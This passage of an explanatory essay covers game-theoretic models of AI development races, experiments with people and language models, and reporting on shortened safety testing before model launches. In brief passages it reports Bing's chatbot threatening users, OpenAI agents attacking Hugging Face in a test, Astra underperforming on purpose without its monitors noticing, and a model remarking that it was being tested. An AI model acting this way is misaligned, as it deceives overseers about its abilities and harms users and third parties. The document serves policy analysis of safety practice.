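At e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of only 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster four times in five. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

### The chance of disaster

The formulas give these probabilities for four sets of values:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
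|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In the row with e = 0.5, en and µ are both 1, so teams that know nothing choose complete safety. With private knowledge, en − e + 1 is 1.5 and the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5) = 0.56. With public knowledge, the risk is 1 − 1/1.5 + 0.5³/1.5 = 0.42. These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has measured e or µ for real companies.

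More teams usually mean more danger. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so it has less to lose by skimping on safety. When capabilities are public, adding teams also shrinks the leader's average lead, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

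Lower enmity reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But for two teams with private knowledge and µ = 1, the risk is still about one in three when enmity (e) is almost zero. A team that added precautions would fall behind, and might lose to a weaker team that took even fewer.

The most surprising result is that the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose, and a leader that learns a rival is close has reason to hurry. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7 percent if capabilities are public. Public knowledge is worse in this case because a weak team can win only if all the teams are weak, which is rare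 when µ is large, whereas a close race requires only two teams with similar capabilities.

Today's leading AI systems have nearly equal published test scores. If those scores measured capability in the race model's sense, Δ would be close to zero and the leader would take almost no precautions. Real companies test their systems and sometimes delay releasing them, so the race model must leave out something important.

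### If safety costs less or the prize is shared

Developers often speak of an "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the computing and time that safety takes away from development. In the model this tax is fixed, since one unit of safety always costs one unit of score. Suppose instead that it costs k units, so that the score is c − ks. The no-information argument then gives

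s = µ/(ken), or 1 if that is larger than 1

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, halving k, the amount by which each unit of safety sets a team back, raises the safety level from 0.5 to 1. If precautions improve the product, as when a model follows instructions more reliably, k can fall to zero or below, and competition no longer reduces safety. Relaxing the assumption about k therefore lowers the risk.

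Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a different model, in which companies may use the saving from cheaper safety to build more powerful and riskier systems, much as a driver with a seatbelt may drive faster. Competition can then wipe out the whole benefit. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out because its teams do not choose how powerful to make the AI. In Modeling Cooperation's account, cheaper safety reliably helps companies that already push performance as far as is practical, because they have little more to gain by taking risks.

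The model also has a single prize, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists ways this could be wrong. Several developers might reach advanced AI at about the same time, or spying, independent discovery or the spread of the technology might stop any one developer from keeping it to itself. Leads have been short and imitation quick in recent years, which suggests the prize may be shared. If the runner-up still makes good profits, e is lower, and so is the risk.

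Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculate the effect of a clause in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If companies pledge half, and value money they give away half as much as money they keep, their effective enmity falls by a third. With two teams, public capabilities, µ = 1, and e = 1 before the pledge, that lowers the probability of disaster from 67 to 52 percent. The clause works only if each company believes that the winner would pay.

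Sharing the market is less reassuring if companies keep overtaking each other, because even a short delay can then take away most of a company's time in the lead. The model has only one finish line, so it cannot represent this.

Nor does it leave room for luck during the race, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule for two competitors. They write about states, but the mathematics works equally well for companies. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first competitor wins with probability

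exp(m·k₁)/(exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Here m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches the original rule. Under that rule, two equally capable teams that know they are equal, with e = 1, take no precautions. When luck also affects the result, they balance gain against cost by choosing s = 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. At m = 4, a team half a point ahead would win 88 percent of the time, and both teams choose a safety level of 0.5.

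Luck therefore usually lowers the risk, because a small cut in precautions no longer guarantees victory. It also weakens the case for secrecy. In one set of simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6, though knowing nothing at all was still the safest.

### If teams can respond and others can be harmed

Each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies watch and respond to each other for years, which could make the outcome safer or more dangerous than the model predicts. A company may hold back because it expects that speeding up would lead its rivals to do the same, or it may cut testing when a rival announces progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when firms can respond over time, a high enough danger rules out racing at full speed, while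 a low enough danger rules out lasting restraint. Companies might also add precautions once they see the danger, although a team that is about to win has the most to lose by stopping.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a company in third place can release a model that helps someone attack a power grid, and experiments can go wrong before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving the winner's precautions a weight γ and the loser's a weight 1 − γ. Without luck, and with two teams that know nothing and e = 1, safety falls from µ/2 to γµ/2. If both teams' precautions count equally and µ = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. Each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the protection, since the rest depends on its rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier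 AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a similar problem in a model with time, where each company considers only part of the danger that its speed adds.

A disaster in the model also leaves the winner with nothing, which suits human extinction better than most other harms. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster keeps a fraction d of the prize, while the losing team gets nothing in either case. Balancing gain and cost for teams that know nothing now gives

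s = µ/n − d/(1 − d), or 0 if that is negative

With two teams and µ = 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 if the winner would keep nothing after a disaster, 0.25 if it would keep a fifth of the prize, and zero if it would keep a third. By this reasoning, companies have the least incentive to prevent harms that fall mostly on other people. Competition may increase the number of such harms the most, even if each is far smaller than the catastrophe Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

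Customers and courts, which the model omits, can restore some of that incentive. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds, in which companies share a market in proportion to their speed and careless companies may be found out. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 a round. Precautions cost $2 a round, and a company that skips them is 1.5 times as fast. If nobody discovers the carelessness, a careless company earns $60 against a careful rival, while a careful one would earn $48. Against a careless rival the figures are $50 and $38, so a company earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does.

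Now suppose there is a one in four chance that customers find out and buy nothing from careless companies that round. Against a careful rival, a careless company earns an average of $45 and a careful one earns $48. Against a careless rival, a careless company averages $37.50 and a careful one $53. Being careful is now more profitable whatever the other company does, at least until the companies get close to a large final prize. A court that made careless companies pay for the damage would have a similar effect. But both depend on someone noticing the fault while the company can still lose money over it, so they would do little to deter a company that expects to escape notice until it has won.

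## Later models and experimental tests

Economists modelled races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the patent-race models of the late 1970s and early 1980s, several firms pay for research towards the same invention, and the first to finish gets the patent. Each firm counts the whole patent as its gain, even though much of that gain is a rival's loss, so together the firms can spend more than it is worth to have the invention sooner. In later versions, firms can watch each other's progress, and one that falls slightly behind may give up unless it can still leapfrog the leader. The worst outcome in these models is wasted money, whereas newer models of AI races add a disaster that ruins every competitor, whichever of them causes it.

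### Three companies and one prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built one of these models in November 2026. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three frontier companies gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

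Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys what all of them own. The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but also spends more months at that level. Slowing down helps only if the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

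Cutting research delays the finish by less than one might expect. Research output in the model grows with the square root of the compute behind it. Compute doubles every six months, so output at a fixed research share doubles every year. Over T months, a company with research share x produces a total proportional to

√x · (2^(T/12) − 1)

The total needed to finish is the same at any speed. With half of its compute in research, a company finishes in 18 months. If it halves that share to 25 percent, T follows from setting the two totals equal:

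√0.25 · (2^(T/12) − 1) = √0.5 · (2^(18/12) − 1)

The right-hand side is 0.707 × 1.828 = 1.293, so 2^(T/12) = 3.586 and T = 22.1 months. The company loses only about four months because its later research runs on much more compute.

Whether it would accept such a delay depends on what a month is worth. Let H be the cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), and a probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.39. Write V for the amount by which H falls if all three companies take one month longer. A company that delays alone achieves only a third of V. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. It therefore waits only if

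V/3 ≥ 0.0025 + 0.025, or V ≥ 0.0825

If a common rule made all three wait together, each would get the full V and none would fall behind. Waiting would then be worthwhile whenever V was at least 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Situation | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
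| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may delay the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took three of the model's inputs, the 75 percent, the 18 months and the number of companies, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed. It cannot show that companies race, or how dangerous it is if they do.

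The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years. By the end, 0.06 percent of a company's compute is more than all the compute it owned at the start. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, reaching the finish under the same rule would take much longer.

### How much the contest explains

Two forces make the companies in this model hurry. They compete for a prize, and each ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to its rivals (an externality). Removing the contest before addressing the externality lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company must first bear all the harm from the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the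 contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

The contest explains less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first, 20 percent if removed second, and 44 percent on average. Below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality alone would make companies go this fast. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed, so the probability used in this model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

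One company can achieve little by holding back alone. If it cuts research to 0.06 percent, the level the common rule would require, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. They slow down a little because each is now more likely to win, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the common rule would bring. The company that held back finishes about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formula its chance of the prize drops from one in three to about one in 100.

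More safety work by every company also reduces the risk less than one might expect. If every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing companies also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also limits research. The White House accord of September 2026 covers safety controls but not speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. In the model, however, companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Real companies depend on that income and would be less willing to give it up.

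Gan finds one other way to reach the pace that a common rule would set, which is for every company to publish its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger that its research added. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors could also use what they publish.

### When competitors can respond

Companies in Gan's model choose a research share and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, where 1 is the top speed of development. There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can occur at any time, with hazard rate λ.

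Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose λ is constant above the safe level. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both prefer racing when λ is below this amount. Suppose also that one company is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever the leader does. The leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing to the safe pace, so it slows down only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

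With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Above 1, a leader would slow down even if its rival did not, so a permanent race cannot be an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, either racing or restraint can last. Both companies would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that waits for a rival who never slows down earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing, and this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

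In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the companies need to trust each other more than they need new incentives, so a promise that everyone can check may be enough. In Gan's model, companies would break a voluntary pledge to go slowly because each gains by speeding up before anyone can respond, so only a binding rule works.

Companies have more trouble checking on each other when they keep their best models to themselves. If rivals see a new model only after a delay L, a company that breaks the truce can build up a lead during that time before anyone responds. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if L is below some limit. Greater danger makes restraint more stable, so it can last despite a longer delay. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit about three times as long at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0.7.

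In the 2013 model, where teams chose their precautions only once, openness about capabilities could make the race more dangerous. In the later model, openness helps because companies that catch a rival cheating can respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a company that stops developing it adds no further risk. Each company is unsure whether its rival is rational. When this doubt is small, the chance that two rational companies race forever shrinks with the square of the doubt, so halving the probability that a rival is irrational cuts that chance to about a quarter.

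### When more competition lowers the risk

Adding companies usually makes these races riskier. In Gan's main case, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and less to safety.

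In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies in markets above a critical size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can make sense for each company because one that stays out may still suffer from a rival's mistake. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They find that mergers or a cautious public competitor sometimes improve matters.

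Fiercer competition between the same companies can instead make mutual restraint possible at lower levels of danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, raising β means that each company's progress hurts its rival more, which lowers the danger threshold for mutual restraint, (1 − g)(α − β). Companies that race side by side then gain little, because each one's progress cancels much of the other's. Gan's contest parameter has the opposite effect, because it rewards a company for arriving first and takes nothing from a pair that arrive together.

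Competition can also favour caution if customers might find out about a company's carelessness, as in the race model in *To regulate or not*, by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), extends that model. Its companies tend to copy strategies that earn more, rather than calculate an equilibrium, so those strategies spread.

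Take first a short race, in which the final prize B matters far more than sales along the way. Careful companies need W rounds to finish, careless ones are s times as fast, and a careless winner loses everything with probability p. Two careful companies share the prize and earn B/(2W) a round. Two careless ones earn (1 − p)sB/(2W), so both do better by being careful if

p > 1 − 1/s

When the two types meet, the careless company takes the whole prize. In a population that is half careful and half careless, a careful company averages B/(4W) and a careless one averages (1 − p) · 3sB/(4W). Care therefore spreads only if

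p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between these limits, companies would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness becomes the norm.

In a long race, sales in each round matter more than the distant prize. With the paper's values and no chance that customers find out about a careless company, care spreads only if p is above 64 percent. If customers find out half the time, care spreads at every value of p, even when p is below a third and the companies would earn more if all were careless. Cimpeanu and colleagues consider this excessive caution and a reason to encourage faster innovation. But their model counts only the companies' gains and losses, and people harmed by a careless product would not consider the caution excessive.

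Cimpeanu and colleagues also find that carelessness becomes rarer when a few companies compete with many others while most compete with only a few. The well-connected companies can set an example that others copy. The simulations use 100 to about 1,000 companies, but there are only a handful of frontier companies, and they all compete with one another. This is closer to the fully connected case, where the benefit does not appear.

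### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, after many had timed out or failed a test on the rules. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other person. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid slightly more.

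After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted they would be. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results had departed from their model. In that group,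 people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups, and the difference was barely significant.

The rules of the game may explain part of this. The risk of a setback grows with the number of Unsafe choices, but even a half-step lead wins the whole prize. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins 110.4 points unless there is a setback. Even in the 90 percent group, that risk is only 10 percent, so the expected payoff is about 99 points. At every level of risk, choosing Unsafe once therefore has a higher expected payoff than always playing Safe.

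Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and concluded that the state of the race mattered more than the level of risk. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. This may be partly because some pairs were more careless than others throughout. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate was much smaller and just missed statistical significance.

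The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and only in the version of the analysis that also accounts for the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Averaged over all situations, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

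Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the idea some support. In a 2012 paper, the economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those far behind took less.

The experiment provides little evidence about how much competition itself adds to the danger, because every participant had a rival. The participants also risked only their own small winnings. A company has a board, lawyers and a reputation to restrain it, but much of the harm it causes may fall on other people. The pattern of responding to a rival's last move applies best to companies. It fits the models in which companies watch each other, but it still needs a test designed to look for it.

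### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players and added races with three, four and five companies. Both researchers from the experiment with people were also on the team. Before interpreting the models' choices, the team tested whether the models understood the game with 41 questions about the rules, the score and the expected payoffs.

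Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the score or miscalculate their expected payoff. Some changed their later choices when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or just changed the required answer format. Pham and colleagues tested seven models and found no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's move or to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

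These results are a poor guide to how companies behave, because a model whose choice changes with the format of its answer is not making a stable trade-off between speed and safety. They are more useful as a warning to researchers who want to replace human participants with language models, since a model can choose Unsafe at a plausible overall rate even when it misinterprets the game.

### Rushed science and lenient inspections

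Scientists compete for the credit for being first. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database records objective measures of quality, such as how well a proposed structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how important its structure would be. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists completed their structures faster but at lower quality.

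Work on promising proteins might be poorer because those proteins are harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at research groups whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups, which suggests that rushing explains at least part of the link. In a separate study, they found that teams beaten to a result received only about 20 percent fewer citations. A race for credit can thus lower quality even when the loser keeps most of the reward.

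The study of protein structures is the evidence here that comes closest to the mechanism in the models, because researchers stopped refining their work for fear that someone else would finish first. An AI company deciding whether to cut testing short faces a similar choice. But a rushed protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and they can improve it later. The study shows that competition can reduce care, but it can't be used to estimate how often less care in AI would lead to serious harm.

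Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), studied vehicle emissions testing, where drivers want their cars to pass but the exhaust harms other people. They used about 28 million tests from more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. The law limited what stations could charge, so they had little room to compete on price. Stations with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

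Competition had the opposite effect in English hospitals after a 2006 reform gave patients more choice while the government fixed prices. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Patients and their doctors wanted good treatment, so hospitals had to compete on quality.

AI companies have both kinds of customer. A business that wants software without hidden faults will reward careful testing if it can recognise the result. A user annoyed by refusals will prefer a model with fewer safeguards, much as a New York driver preferred a lenient inspector, and the victims of a cyberattack carried out with that model have no say in the sale. AI companies can also compete on price and raw ability, so we can't infer from either case how strong these pressures are for them.

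## How competition enters the decision to release a model

Competitive pressures converge when a model is nearly finished and a company has to set its launch date. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from the companies' published documents and from unnamed employees, and the two sources often conflict.

### From training to launch

While training a model, developers regularly save copies of it, called checkpoints, and testers start on an early one before training ends. This saves time, but the results apply to the released model only if later training changed it little. When training overruns and the launch date stays the same, testers have to do more of their work on early checkpoints.

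Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make a biological weapon, and check whether it stays within its instructions. A model may fail a task only because testers didn't give it the right tools or phrase the request well, so they have to try many set-ups to find the most it can do. If they are short of time, they try fewer, and the model can look less dangerous than it is.

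Some tests now take place before a company's own staff may use a model widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI tightened its rules and paused internal work that did not meet them.

Outside testers need a nearly finished model, so they start late and can lose a day of testing for every day that training overruns. They include government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, non-profits and paid specialists. The company decides who gets access and for how long, so testers who hope to be invited back have some reason to keep their complaints quiet. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports wider doubts about evaluators' independence, because some have close ties to the industry and share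 its investors and funders.

The developers then add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, put filters around it and use other software to monitor it. Each change needs another round of tests, and some safeguards use chips that could otherwise serve customers. OpenAI monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing. A company that runs out of time can release the model to a few customers first, which is safer than a full launch and still lets the company announce the model.

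At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A high danger rating does not by itself stop a launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, was also the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring, tightened its filters and released the model. The leaders therefore have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and a rival's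 launch may sway a close decision.

The system card is the easiest step to postpone, because customers can use a model without one. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day. Six days later, it added more detail about the limits of its alignment tests, and 19 days after launch it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

### The chatbots of February 2023

Google and Microsoft responded to ChatGPT about ten weeks after it went online. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on an early form of GPT-4. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

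In long conversations, Bing's chatbot threatened some users, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said that very long chats could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people talking to the chatbot for entertainment.

Microsoft had some warning. It had tested the chatbot in India in late 2022, and that November a user there complained on its support forum about similar rudeness. More testing time would have helped only if someone had acted on such complaints. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had run tests in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

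Two Google reviewers recommended against releasing Bard, the New York Times reported in April 2023. According to the newspaper's sources, the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to launch, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to consider. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, calling it an experiment.

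The same article quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He added that the first company with a product wins in the long term just because it started first. Schillace was one executive among many, but his email is unusually clear evidence that someone inside a company weighed fixing problems against the risk that a rival would launch first.

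### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the work said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of them said the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

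OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company had not cut corners, and that it had held back some audio and video features for further safety work. A member of the testing team agreed that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming.

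The fallback plan was a real precaution, but it let OpenAI keep its launch date whatever the tests found. The Safety Advisory Group also had to accept having little time to study the results.

The week covered only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, more than 100 outside red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) tested successive versions from early March to late June. They had about ten weeks before launch and continued for six weeks afterwards. OpenAI eventually rated GPT-4o a medium risk, low enough to release under its rules, and the employees who complained had also expected it to pass. A longer test might well have led to the same decision. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

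### Months, weeks or days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days, sometimes less than a week, to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports one current tester's complaint that the company should be getting more careful, not less. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says the shorter periods applied to outside groups as well as OpenAI's own staff. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

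OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its work more efficient and it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework but did not say how many days testers had.

System cards and testers' reports give a few firmer figures. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by itself, has reported how much time it had to test two of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

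| Model | Testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks | One week |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About ten weeks |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About four weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days |

These figures show that outside groups often have weeks rather than months to test a model. They do not show a steady decline in testing time, because they come from different groups doing different work, and METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o3. METR's three weeks with o3 are compatible with the Financial Times report, since other testers could have had less. METR described its work on o3 as preliminary and done in a short time. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected to learn little without substantial further experiments,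 given how often the model remarked that it was being tested.

The comparison with GPT-4 makes the change look larger than it is, because OpenAI spent those six months improving the model's behaviour as well as testing it. OpenAI also releases far more models now, about one every 23 days in 2026. At that rate, testing each model for six months would mean testing about eight at a time.

Automation can explain part of the shorter time. Suppose the old tests took 180 days. If people have to do a share h of the work at their own pace, and software does the rest a times as fast as before, the new tests take

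180 × (h + (1 − h)/a) days

If software could do all the work (h = 0), it would have to be about 26 times as fast to finish in a week. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, that part alone takes 18 days. Hiring more testers could shorten that part, but it cannot speed up a test in which a model works on one task for several days.

Software is well suited to trying thousands of known kinds of attack, so a short automated test can be better than a long manual one. OpenAI uses other models to write prompts that try to get around Astra's safeguards, and half of the prompts in one set of tests came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. In an automated test of malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, which means the share that succeeded fell to about one eighteenth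 of its previous level.

More time may also add little if the test is weak. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities, the model could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. Running such a test for three more weeks would not make its results more trustworthy, but testers could use the time to design a better test.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

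Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card (Google's name for a system card) with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for its most powerful new models, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming.

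Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. It is six pages long, and in it Google promises a detailed report once the whole 2.5 series is generally available. Google kept this policy of one full report per family for later models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warned in Fortune that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity might then get no separate results, although they can behave very differently from the original. Similarly, OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version.

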